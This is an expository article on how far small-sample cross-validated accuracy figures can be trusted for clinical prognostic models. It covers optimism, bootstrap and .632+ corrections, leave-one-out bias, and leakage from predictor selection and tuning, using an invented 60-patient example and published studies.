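# How far to trust accuracy figures from small-sample cross-validation, in prognostic models and in AI evaluations

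## Prognostic models, cross-validation and the headline figure

A prognostic model is a rule that uses what doctors know about a patient today to predict what will happen to that patient later, such as death within a year or the return of a cancer. Researchers fit the rule to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 600 such models for covid-19 alone. Very few clinical prediction models of any kind reach routine use, and they list small samples among the reasons.

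In the smaller studies, readers usually see a single number first. In an invented example used throughout, a research team follows 60 patients for a year after treatment; 48 survive and 12 die. The team fits a model that predicts who will die and reports 85% cross-validated accuracy, meaning the prediction was right for 51 of the 60.

Is the 85% figure too high, so that the model would do worse on new patients? Even if nothing pushes it upward, how far off could it be by chance, given that it rests on 60 people? Similar questions apply to evaluations of AI systems that use only a few dozen test items.

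### What the model is and how researchers fit it

*Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) describes a prognostic model as a formal combination of several predictors that gives a patient's risk of a specific endpoint. The model needs a startpoint (here, the end of treatment), an endpoint (death) and a period (one year). The paper's standard example, the Nottingham Prognostic Index, combines tumour size, tumour grade and the number of affected lymph nodes into one score for women with newly diagnosed breast cancer. Its developers used data from 387 women, so even well-known models can come from modest samples.

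Logistic regression is the usual tool for predicting a yes/no outcome. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) explain the arithmetic in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*. To get a patient's risk, one multiplies each predictor's value by its weight, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

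Suppose the team's model has an intercept of −2.5 and three yes/no predictors: spread to the lymph nodes (weight 1.2), age over 70 (0.8) and poor kidney function (1.5). A patient with none of them has a sum of −2.5 and a risk of about 8%. With the first two the sum is −0.5 and the risk 38%; with all three it is 1.0 and the risk 73%. Fitting the model means choosing the intercept and the weights so that these risks agree as closely as possible with who actually died. (When the outcome is the time until death rather than death within a fixed period, researchers mostly use a relative of this method, Cox regression.)

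An outcome event is one occurrence of what the model predicts. The invented study has 60 patients but only 12 events, so the model can learn what distinguishes the patients who die only from those 12. Real datasets can also have far fewer events than patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) use a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack that is based on 2,188 patients, of whom 135 died.

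### Five folds of twelve

The team could score the model on the same 60 patients that determined its weights, but that would be like grading students on questions whose answers they had in advance. It could also put some patients aside for testing, at the price of fitting the model to fewer people and testing it on fewer still. Cross-validation is a way of using every patient for both jobs, though never at the same time. With five folds it goes like this:

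1. The team shuffles the 60 patients and deals them into five groups, or folds, of 12.
2. It sets the first fold aside and fits a model to the other 48 patients, repeating every step that it uses to build the real model, including any selection of predictors.
3. It applies this temporary model to the 12 patients in the first fold and counts the correct predictions.
4. It does the same with each of the other folds, fitting a fresh model every time.
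5. It combines the results. If the five counts are 11, 10, 9, 11 and 10, the total is 51 of 60, or 85%. Because the folds are equal in size, averaging the five accuracies gives the same answer.

At the end, each patient has one prediction, from a model that the team fitted without that patient. The team then discards the five temporary models and fits the model it publishes to all 60 patients. The 85% therefore measures the accuracy of the temporary models, not the published one. Since the team used the same procedure to fit all of them, with each temporary model fitted to four fifths of the data, the 85% is best read as an estimate of how well that procedure works.

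When events are scarce, a purely random shuffle can spread them unevenly, putting five of the 12 deaths in one fold and none in another. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, recommend stratified folds for yes/no outcomes, which keep the share of events in each fold as equal as the numbers allow. In the example, each fold would have two or three deaths.

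Collins and colleagues give 5 and 10 as the usual numbers of folds, and warn against picking the number after seeing the results. In leave-one-out cross-validation, every patient is a fold, so the team fits 60 models, each to 59 patients, and tests each on the one left over. There is only one way to split the patients like this, so shuffling them doesn't change the result. Repeated cross-validation reduces the effect of the shuffle by running the whole five-fold procedure perhaps ten times, with a new random split each time, and averaging the results.

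| Scheme, for 60 patients | Patients used in each fit | Patients tested each time | Temporary models | Predictions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 48 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 59 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 5-fold, repeated 10 times | 48 | 12 | 50 | 10 |

The last row does not provide much more evidence than the first, because all 600 predictions rest on the same 12 deaths. Repeating cross-validation makes the result depend less on one arbitrary split of the data, but Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that it creates no new patients.

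The idea of fitting on one part of a sample and testing on another is older than cross-validation. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, finds it in a 1931 study and credits Mosteller and Tukey (1968) with the first clear general statement of the leave-one-out version. Stone's contribution was to use the method to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. Geisser developed the same approach independently and called it "predictive sample reuse" in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975). Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

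### Accuracy, the C-statistic and calibration

Accuracy is the share of patients whose outcome the model predicts correctly. But a logistic model produces risks, and a risk of 38% is neither right nor wrong about a single patient. To calculate accuracy, the team has to choose a threshold and count every patient whose risk is above it as a predicted death.

The larger problem is what the 85% should be compared with. Since 48 of the 60 patients survived, someone who predicts survival for everyone, without looking at a single record, is right 80% of the time. The model beats that empty rule by three patients. Nor does the total reveal which patients the model got right, as some possible results show:

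| Rule | Survivors predicted correctly (of 48) | Deaths predicted correctly (of 12) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for everyone | 48 | 0 | 80% |
| Model A | 45 | 6 | 85% |
| Model B | 41 | 10 | 85% |
| Model C | 35 | 12 | 78% |

Models A and B have the same headline figure, although A misses half the deaths and B misses two. Model C finds every patient who will die but raises 13 false alarms, so it scores below the empty rule. A clinic would probably still want Model C if the next step for a high-risk patient is a harmless extra check-up. The headline figure becomes more misleading as the event gets rarer. With one death in 100 patients, the empty rule scores 99%.

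Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a real case in which improving a model lowered its accuracy. The model, ADNEX, estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. This is diagnosis rather than prognosis, but the measures work the same way. With a risk of 10% or more counted as high, ADNEX classified 710 of 894 women correctly, or 79%. But it underestimated risk on average, as 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the estimates, accuracy fell. More women were then classed as high risk, so the model missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Accuracy gives these two errors equal weight, though few surgeons would consider them equally bad.

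The C-statistic doesn't require a threshold. It is calculated by pairing each patient who died with each patient who survived, which gives 12 × 48 = 576 pairs in the example. The C-statistic is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died, with ties counting half. If the model did so in 461 pairs, the C-statistic is 0.80. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The empty rule gives everyone the same risk, so its C-statistic is exactly 0.5, which shows that it can't distinguish between patients. For a yes/no outcome, the C-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and many papers report it as the AUC or AUROC. What counts as a good value depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high in a field with strong predictors, and 0.6 in a field where prediction is harder.

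In a small cross-validation, the C-statistic also depends on how the team combines the folds. If the team calculates a C-statistic for each of the five folds and averages them, it compares patients only within their own fold. With two or three deaths per fold, that uses 114 of the 576 pairs. If the team pools all 60 predictions before calculating the C-statistic, it uses every pair but compares risks from different temporary models. A paper should state which method the team used, since the two can give different results.

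The C-statistic does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five of the patients assigned a 20% risk have the event. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the C-statistic unchanged, though doctors relying on those risks would send nobody for advanced surgery. One common summary of calibration is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Collins and colleagues describe this as typical of a model that has fitted the quirks of its development data.

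A model can perform well on one measure and poorly on another, and a paper that reports only accuracy does not show this. When Riley and colleagues applied their heart-attack model to 38,642 further patients, the C-statistic was 0.81 and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, but the calibration slope was 0.72. The predictions matched outcomes well up to a risk of about 15%, but patients with a predicted risk above 30% died considerably less often than predicted.

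### Four things the 85% could mean

The narrowest reading of the figure is that it describes accuracy on the 60 patients themselves. If the team had fitted its model to all 60 and then scored it on the same patients, the result would be the model's apparent performance. This would quite likely be above 85%, because the model's weights would have been fitted to those patients. Statisticians use the term "optimism" for the difference between apparent performance and performance on new patients from the same population. Cross-validation is meant to estimate performance on new patients instead, but a headline figure that isn't labelled "cross-validated", or something equivalent, may well be apparent performance.

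A more useful claim is about how well the model will perform on the next patients from the same population. Estimating this from the development data alone is called internal validation. Cross-validation is one way to do it, and TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for these studies, requires authors to specify which method they used. The 85% can in principle support this claim, and the two opening questions are about how well it does so. The same population includes only people whom the same kind of clinic would have admitted and treated in the same way, with the same measurements.

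Readers often want to know how well a model will work for patients elsewhere. Cross-validation provides little evidence of that, because all five folds came from one clinic. Testing it requires external validation, in which researchers apply the finished model, unchanged, to patients from another place, time or setting. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model of breast cancer recurrence fitted to 1,546 women in Rotterdam. Among 686 patients in a German study, recurrence within five years was 27% more frequent than the model predicted. The Nottingham index has been externally validated many times, including on 9,149 Danish patients.

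No measure of accuracy settles whether a model is useful in care. Van Calster and colleagues flatly reject the idea that good discrimination and calibration show a model can guide decisions. Judging usefulness requires weighing missed cases against false positives, which net benefit does. It is the proportion of patients who are true positives minus the proportion who are false positives, with each false positive scaled down according to how much less it matters than a missed case. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, where one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary advanced operations, net benefit is 0.44. Treating every woman as high risk gives 0.43 on the same data. The gain from using the model is equivalent to about 14 correctly treated cancers per 1,000 women. That may be well worth having, but it can't be inferred from the model's excellent C-statistic of 0.91.

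Even a favourable net benefit is calculated from decisions that doctors might make. To learn whether patients do better, researchers have to compare care with the model against care without it. Steyerberg and colleagues cite a randomised trial in back pain, STarTBack, in which treatment matched to predicted risk reduced disability more than standard care did and saved money. Such evidence is scarce. Among 86 papers on prognostic models in leading general medical journals from 2006 to 2009, Steyerberg and colleagues counted 61 that developed a model and two that examined a model's impact. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a more recent review of 77 models, found no impact studies.

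## Optimism and the methods that correct it

A model with an apparent C-statistic of 0.90 that achieves 0.80 on new patients from the same population has an optimism of 0.10. For error measures, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive value always means that the model looks better than it is. Chance can make the optimism in any one study larger, smaller or even negative. Statistical corrections therefore try to estimate the expected optimism, the average over many samples of the same size.

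### Why a model does too well on its own patients

Suppose the team adds a predictor that has nothing to do with survival, such as birth in an even-numbered month. Among 12 deaths, the split between even and odd months will be 8 to 4 or more lopsided about 39% of the time. Nothing in the data distinguishes such a chance pattern from a real effect, so the fit gives the predictor a weight. That weight improves the model's score on the same 60 patients but worsens its predictions for the next 60, who don't share the chance pattern. With 120 deaths, a split of 80 to 40 or more lopsided would turn up in fewer than one sample in 2,000, so the fit would pick up much less noise.

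The statistician Bradley Efron expressed this mechanism as a formula. Let $y_i$ be the outcome of patient $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction, take the squared difference as the error, and imagine drawing a fresh outcome for each of the same $n$ patients. Then

$$\text{expected optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

The covariance measures how closely a patient's prediction follows that patient's own outcome. If a patient did unexpectedly well by pure chance and the fit raised the prediction as a result, the apparent error shrinks, though a fresh outcome would not repeat the luck. A rule that the team fixed before seeing the data has a covariance of zero, and so no expected optimism. (The 2 comes from expanding the square. The term $-2y\hat y$ lowers the average error when $y$ and $\hat y$ move together, and a fresh outcome doesn't move with the prediction.)

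The sum is easy to work out for least squares, the standard way of fitting a numerical outcome such as a quality-of-life score. Each fitted weight adds $\sigma^2$ to it, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of whatever the predictors can't explain. With $p$ weights the expected optimism is $2p\sigma^2/n$. For 10 predictors:

| Patients | Apparent error | Error on fresh outcomes | Expected optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
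| 60 | 0.83σ² | 1.17σ² | 0.33σ² |
| 600 | 0.98σ² | 1.02σ² | 0.03σ² |

With 60 patients, the apparent error is below σ², which is the average error of someone who knew the true relationship exactly. The intercept also counts as a weight, the eleventh, which raises 0.33 to 0.37. With 600 patients, the optimism would be a tenth as large. The strength of the predictors doesn't appear in the formula, so ten worthless predictors produce as much optimism as ten good ones. The formula assumes that the team chose the ten in advance. Choosing them from a longer list after looking at the outcomes adds more optimism.

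### Harrell's bootstrap correction

The C-statistic has no comparably simple formula, so researchers estimate its optimism by resampling. The usual method in clinical work is the bootstrap correction associated with the statistician Frank Harrell. It imitates the original problem on a smaller scale, with the 60 patients standing in for the whole population and random draws from them standing in for studies:

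1. The team fits its model to all 60 patients and calculates the apparent C-statistic, say 0.90.
2. It draws 60 patients at random from the 60, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear two or three times in this bootstrap sample and others not at all.
3. It builds a new model on the bootstrap sample and calculates the C-statistic there.
4. It applies that same model, unchanged, to the original 60 patients and calculates the C-statistic again.
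5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, perhaps 200 times. Suppose the bootstrap models average 0.93 on their own samples and 0.84 on the original data. The estimated optimism is 0.93 − 0.84 = 0.09.
6. It subtracts this from the apparent value: 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

Austin and Steyerberg, in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, call for at least 100 repetitions and stress that step 3 must include everything the team did to build the original model, including selecting predictors. If the team selects predictors once and then only refits their weights, the correction misses the optimism from selection. An advantage over cross-validation is that the corrected figure applies to the model fitted to all 60 patients, which is the one the team publishes.

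The method has a weak point in step 4. A bootstrap sample of 60 contains about 38 different patients on average, so the team tests each bootstrap model on "new" data that consist largely of patients used to fit it. This does little harm when the model is a logistic regression with a few predictors. But more flexible models can fit individual patients almost perfectly, which makes the C-statistic in step 4 too high and the estimated optimism too small.

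That probably explains a result in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023). They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 9.6 million mental health visits in order to predict suicide within 90 days. The bootstrap-corrected AUC was 0.88 and the cross-validated AUC was 0.83. On 3.75 million later visits, the model's AUC was 0.81. Patients and record-keeping changed somewhat between the two periods, which may explain some of the fall, but not why two estimates from the same data disagreed. The problem arose despite the millions of visits because suicide followed only 2,318 of them and the model had over a hundred predictors.

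### The .632 estimate and its repair

One remedy for the overlap is to test each bootstrap model only on the patients missing from its sample, about 22 of the 60. Statisticians call this the out-of-bag estimate. It errs in the other direction, because a model that has learned from 38 different patients will usually predict worse than one that has learned from 60. Efron's .632 estimate mixes this pessimistic figure with the optimistic apparent one:

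$$C_{.632} = 0.368\,C_{\text{apparent}} + 0.632\,C_{\text{out-of-bag}}$$

The weight 0.632 is approximately $1 - 1/e$, the chance that a given patient appears in a large bootstrap sample. If the apparent value is 0.90 and the out-of-bag value is 0.76, the .632 estimate is $0.368 \times 0.90 + 0.632 \times 0.76 = 0.81$.

The fixed weights fail when a model overfits completely. For example, a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar patient on record is always right on its own data, because each patient's closest match is that same patient. Its apparent C-statistic is therefore 1. If the predictors are pure noise, the out-of-bag value is about 0.5, and the formula gives 0.368 × 1 + 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.68, even though the rule has no predictive value.

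Efron and Robert Tibshirani repaired this in 1997 with the .632+ estimate, which gives more weight to the out-of-bag figure the more the model overfits. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures*, write it out for the C-statistic. The weight on the out-of-bag value becomes

$$w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368R}, \qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{apparent}} - C_{\text{out-of-bag}}}{C_{\text{apparent}} - 0.5}$$

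and the apparent value gets $1 - w$. $R$ is the share of the model's apparent advantage over a coin toss that disappears on unseen patients. For the copying rule $R$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and the estimate falls to 0.5, as it should. In the milder example $R$ is 0.35 and $w$ is 0.73, which moves the estimate only from 0.81 to 0.80. The repair has a side effect. The method replaces any out-of-bag value under 0.5 with 0.5, so for a worthless model with an apparent value above 0.5 the estimate can miss only on the high side.

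### Which corrections come closest

Finding out which method works best requires knowing the right answer. Researchers usually get it by taking a very large dataset, drawing small samples from it as though each were a separate study, and using the remaining patients to measure the performance that the corrections try to estimate. The comparisons describe sample size in events per variable: the number of events divided by the number of candidate predictors. With 12 deaths and three predictors, the invented study has four. (If events are the majority, the count uses the non-events instead.)

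Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) published an influential comparison of these methods, *Internal validation of predictive models*. They drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from a set of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic model with eight predictors to each sample, which gave between 5 and 80 events per variable. The worst method was the split sample, in which a team fits the model to one part of its data and tests it once on the rest. Its estimates were too low and varied widely. Cross-validation with a tenth of the patients left out at a time had little bias or variability, but it didn't suit every performance measure. Steyerberg and colleagues recommended the bootstrap.

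Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, used samples closer in size to the invented study. They made 50 small datasets from records of prenatal screening for Down syndrome, each with 15 or 16 cases and four times as many controls, and fitted models with three predictors. They also made 150 datasets from Scottish birth records, each with 25 or 26 emergency caesareans and about four controls per case, and fitted models with five predictors. On average, the apparent C-statistic was 0.915 against a true 0.886 for Down syndrome, and 0.741 against 0.681 for caesareans. Although both designs have about five events per variable, the caesarean models, which were weaker, had about twice the optimism (0.060 against 0.029).

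| Method | Bias in the C-statistic | Size of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample (two thirds, one third) | Too low for caesareans, none clear for Down syndrome | Largest |
| Leave-one-out | Too low in both | Larger than with the best methods |
| 10-fold, run once | None clear | Larger than with the bootstrap |
| 10-fold, repeated 20 times | None clear | Among the smallest |
| Bootstrap correction, 200 samples | None clear | Among the smallest |
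| Leave-pair-out | None clear | Among the smallest |

A single run of 10-fold cross-validation was right on average, but its result depended heavily on how the patients were randomly split into folds. Smith and colleagues ran it 50 times on one of the Down syndrome datasets, with the same patients and the same model-building procedure, and the C-statistic ranged from 0.805 to 0.964. The range narrowed to 0.869–0.901 with 20 repetitions per run, and to 0.876–0.893 with the bootstrap.

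Smith and colleagues then simulated 1,000 datasets per setting to see where the three best methods differ. With ten or more events per variable, the methods differed little. With five or fewer, the bootstrap's estimates tended to be too high and cross-validation's too low, and cross-validation was less biased. The bootstrap's estimates varied less, though, so its overall error was often smaller with very few events. The invented study has four events per variable, a range where neither method is clearly better, so the team could reasonably report both figures.

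The case against splitting the sample is much clearer. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 16,237 Canadian heart failure patients, drawing 1,000 samples at each size from 5 to 100 events per variable. Estimates from splitting in half varied so much that their mean squared error was larger than that of the uncorrected apparent performance. The apparent figure is known to be too high, but it uses all the patients, and it usually came closer to the truth than a held-out figure from half of them. Bootstrap correction did better than either, and from 20 events per variable upward its results hardly differed from those in the independent patients. At 100 events per variable there was little left to correct, since the apparent C-statistic was 0.746 and the true one was 0.741.

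These comparisons involve logistic models with at most ten predictors. In genomics, a team may have fewer than 100 patients and measurements of several thousand genes. Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005), in *Prediction error estimation*, compared methods for that situation on simulated, gene-expression and protein data. Apparent and split-sample estimates were seriously biased in small studies. Leave-one-out and 10-fold cross-validation had the least bias for all four types of classifier tested, along with .632+ for three of them. The .632+ estimate was quite biased when a small sample contained a strong signal.

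Leave-one-out was among the best methods for Molinaro and colleagues and among the worst for Smith and colleagues. Most of the conflict is explained by what each group measured. Molinaro and colleagues estimated prediction error, which can be calculated for each patient separately and then averaged. Smith and colleagues estimated the C-statistic, which compares pairs of patients, and under leave-one-out the predictions for the two patients in each pair come from different models.

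### When cross-validation gives a figure that is too low

All cross-validation tends to underrate the published model slightly, because the temporary models learn from fewer patients. For a least-squares model with 10 weights fitted to $n$ patients, the expected error on fresh outcomes is about $\sigma^2(1 + 10/n)$. That is $1.17\sigma^2$ for a model fitted to all 60 patients, $1.21\sigma^2$ for the 48 patients in five-fold cross-validation, and $1.33\sigma^2$ for the 30 in a half-and-half split. In leave-one-out, with 59 patients, the difference is negligible, so many textbooks describe the method as nearly unbiased, which is correct for prediction error.

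For the C-statistic, leave-one-out has a different and sometimes much larger problem. Take five patients, two of whom die, and a model that ignores all predictors and gives everyone the death rate of its training data. Fitted to all five, it gives each patient 40%, so its C-statistic is 0.5, like that of the empty rule. Leave-one-out produces something else:

| Patient left out | Deaths among the other four | Predicted risk |
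|---|---|---|
| Either patient who died | 1 | 25% |
| Any of the three survivors | 2 | 50% |

Leaving out a patient who died lowers the death rate among the remaining patients, and leaving out a survivor raises it, so each patient who died gets a lower predicted risk than each survivor. All six pairs are in the wrong order, and the C-statistic is 0, the worst possible value.

A larger sample makes the shift smaller but doesn't remove it. With 12 deaths among 60 patients, the model predicts a risk of 11/59, or 18.6%, for those who died and 12/59, or 20.3%, for those who survived, so it still ranks all 576 pairs in the wrong order. Accuracy is unaffected here because both risks are far below 50%, and the model, like the empty rule, predicts survival for everyone. But if 30 of the 60 had died, the predicted risk would be just under 50% for every death and just over 50% for every survivor, and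 accuracy would be zero as well. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) works out the general case and shows that the distortion grows as the real signal weakens.

A real model has predictors as well as a base rate, so its results lie between the true value and this extreme. Geroldinger and colleagues simulated 12 scenarios with 50 or 100 patients, events in 25% or 50% of them, and predictors with strong, weak or no effects. They created 1,000 datasets for each scenario and checked every model on 100,000 further simulated patients. Leave-one-out gave the worst estimates of the C-statistic of all the methods they compared. In the worst scenario, its estimate was too low by 0.274 on average for ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights towards zero. The bias for ordinary logistic regression in the same scenario was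 about a quarter of that. Shrinking the weights pulls all predictions towards the base rate, so small shifts in the base rate determine more of the comparisons. Statisticians often recommend shrinkage for small samples, so a team that used leave-one-out C-statistics to choose between the two methods could easily reject the better one.

The same thing happens with real data. Geroldinger and colleagues modelled diabetes in 198 people from a county in Virginia, 29 of whom had the disease. Leave-one-out gave ridge regression a value of 0.468, apparently worse than guessing, and ordinary logistic regression 0.54. The other corrections gave the two methods similar and higher values. At the time, the standard logistic regression procedure in SAS, a statistics package widely used in medicine, had only one built-in form of cross-validation, a one-step approximation to leave-one-out.

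Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, named the effect "distributional bias" and described it as a kind of leakage, because the average outcome in the training data reveals the outcome of the patient left out. A rule that simply predicts the negative of the training average gets a perfect AUC of 1 on any dataset. The leak instead lowers the AUC of models not designed to exploit it. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, logistic regression with shrinkage averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.48.

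The bias has much less effect on models with a real signal. When Austin and colleagues removed it from four published medical analyses, the AUCs rose by 0.005 to 0.021. So a leave-one-out C-statistic of 0.82 is unlikely to be badly wrong because of this bias, but a value near or below 0.5 may be weak evidence about the model.

Pooling the predictions from larger folds causes a weaker form of the same problem. Even with stratified folds of two or three deaths each, the invented team's temporary models are trained on data with a death rate of either 20.8% or 18.8%. With pooled predictions, a model that predicts only the base rate gets a C-statistic of 0.44 instead of 0.5. Parker and colleagues recommend calculating the C-statistic within each fold and averaging the results, which avoids this problem.

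Leave-one-out has only one patient per fold, so averaging within folds is impossible. Austin and colleagues instead remove one more patient from each training set, chosen at random from those with the opposite outcome to the patient left out. In the invented study, every temporary model would then learn from 11 deaths and 47 survivors. Parker and colleagues proposed essentially the same correction 17 years earlier.

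Leave-pair-out cross-validation solves the problem more directly. The team leaves out one patient who died and one who survived, fits a model to the other 58, and checks which of the two has the higher predicted risk. It does this for all 576 pairs, and the share ranked correctly is the C-statistic. Both risks in each comparison come from the same model, so a model that predicts only the base rate ties every pair and scores 0.5. The result also doesn't depend on how the patients are shuffled. Smith and colleagues devised the method for their study and then found that machine-learning researchers had already described it. It can take a lot of computing time, as 50 events among 100 patients would mean fitting 2,500 models. Smith and colleagues also suspect that it works less well when the team selects predictors from the data, because each model is fitted to all but two of the patients and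 will tend to include the same predictors.

Geroldinger and colleagues found that, for estimating the C-statistic, leave-pair-out and repeated five-fold cross-validation, the bootstrap correction and .632+ were too similar to recommend one over the others. So for an ordinary logistic model, a reader can accept any of these methods, but should be more wary of a single split, a single run of 10-fold cross-validation or a pooled leave-one-out C-statistic.

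### Right on average

A good correction gives an estimate that would be about right on average if many teams repeated the study, each with its own 60 patients. One team has only one sample, which may happen to contain patients who are unusually easy or hard to predict. In the 50 Down syndrome datasets of Smith and colleagues, the apparent C-statistic ranged from 0.761 to 0.993, while the true performance of the 50 models ranged from 0.817 to 0.903. Subtracting the average optimism of 0.029 from every apparent value would make the estimates correct on average, but the luckiest team would still report 0.964 and the unluckiest 0.732, both outside the range of true performance.

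## How a cross-validated accuracy can still be too high

Cross-validated accuracy is right on average only if the team repeats, within each fold, every step that used the outcomes. Choosing the predictors is usually such a step, as is choosing how strongly to shrink the weights, or choosing a random forest because it did better than logistic regression. If the team does one of these steps once, on all 60 patients, the 12 patients in each test fold have already helped to shape the model they are used to test. This leakage of information from the test cases into the fitting or choice of the model can make the accuracy figure too high, even if the team runs the five folds correctly.

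Researchers measure how much a cross-validation procedure overestimates accuracy by running it on data that contain no signal. They generate random numbers as predictors, or shuffle the outcomes among real patients. With two groups of equal size, every prediction rule then has a true accuracy of 50%. If the procedure's accuracy estimates average more than 50% over many such datasets, the excess is bias.

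### Choosing predictors before making the folds

The bias is worst in studies that measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. A team can't sensibly use all the genes, so it picks those whose activity differs most between, say, patients who relapsed and patients who didn't, then cross-validates a model built on those genes.

Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, describes a test of this on pure noise. He and his colleagues generated datasets of 20 samples, each with 6,000 random gene values, and arbitrarily labelled ten samples as one class and ten as the other. A fair evaluation should give about 10 errors in 20.

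| How they evaluated the model | Errors among the 20 samples |
|---|---|
| On the samples used to fit it | None in 98.2% of datasets |
| Leave-one-out, genes chosen beforehand on all 20 | None in 90.2% of datasets |
| Leave-one-out, genes chosen afresh each time | Median of 11, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validation that started after the choice of genes was hardly better than none. (The median of 11 rather than 10 probably comes from the leave-one-out bias described earlier, which tilts predictions towards the wrong class.)

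The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) has a similar example, with 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 random predictors. With 50 cases, a random predictor's correlation with the outcome is typically about 0.14 in size, but the 100 strongest of 5,000 will all exceed roughly 0.33 by chance. Hastie and colleagues picked the 100 strongest using all the data, then cross-validated a rule that copies the class of the most similar case. The average error was 3%, although the true error rate was 50%. Because they had picked the predictors using all 50 cases, the chance correlations also held in the cases later used for testing. If they had picked the predictors using only the training cases in each fold, those correlations would not have carried over to the test cases.

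The gap is smaller in real data, because some of the signal is genuine. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two datasets: 62 colon tissues, 40 of them tumours, and 72 samples from two types of leukaemia. With genes chosen on all the data, a rule using three genes had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia. When they chose the genes again inside each of ten folds, the error was about 15% for colon and about 5% for leukaemia. The bias was smaller for leukaemia because its two classes are easier to tell apart.

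Ambroise and McLachlan also point out that when a team properly repeats the selection in each fold, the folds will generally produce different sets of genes, with at most a few in common. So if a paper first presents its list of selected predictors and then cross-validates a model using that fixed list, the accuracy is suspect, however many folds the team used.

Simon describes a study that used gene activity to predict whether breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes would spread within five years. Among the 44 women who stayed free of disease, the model misclassified 12 (27%) by the flawed method and 18 (41%) when the researchers cross-validated every step. They reported both figures but put the correct one only in an online supplement, and the other received more attention.

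### Reporting the best tuned score

Many methods have a setting that the ordinary fit doesn't determine, such as the strength of shrinkage in ridge regression. Teams usually tune it by running cross-validation for each candidate value and keeping the value with the best score. This is a reasonable way to choose the setting, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as the model's accuracy. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone with first clearly separating the use of cross-validation to choose a setting from its use to estimate accuracy.

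Suppose that $K$ settings are all equally good and that each score is as likely to fall above the true accuracy as below it. If the scores are independent, the chance that the best one flatters the model is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K$$

which is 97% for five settings and 99.9% for ten. Scores from the same patients tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance, but the best score still leans upwards.

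The formula comes from *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006), which also measured the size of the bias. Varma and Simon simulated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random gene values per sample. They tuned two methods, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine. Shrunken centroids pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the closer average. The tuned setting controls how strongly it pulls. A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest gap it can find. For this method, they chose the genes afresh in every fold, so tuning was the only source of leakage.

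The best cross-validated accuracy found during tuning averaged 62.2% for shrunken centroids and 58.3% for the support vector machine. On 20,000 new samples, both were right 50.0% of the time. The overestimate was sometimes much larger than average, with shrunken centroids appearing to be more than 70% accurate in 18.5% of the datasets.

The remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts the tuning inside the folds. (Statisticians also use a second, inner loop to estimate the error of the estimate, but here the inner loop is for tuning.) For the invented study it works like this:

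1. The team sets aside an outer fold of 12 patients.
2. It runs a complete five-fold cross-validation on the other 48 for every candidate setting, and picks the setting with the best score.
3. It fits a model with that setting to all 48 and scores it on the 12.
4. It does the same for the other four outer folds and combines the five results, ignoring the scores from the inner loop.

With ten candidate settings, nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds requires fitting 5 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 255 models. The selected settings may differ between outer folds, which is acceptable because the accuracy estimate applies to the whole procedure of tuning and then fitting. To produce the published model, the team repeats this procedure on all 60 patients.

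When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation to tune shrunken centroids, the average estimated error was 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. The leave-one-out bias is again the likelier cause, since their outer loop was leave-one-out. They attribute the difference to fitting on 39 samples instead of 40, but a fortieth sample can't lower the true error when the data contain no signal.

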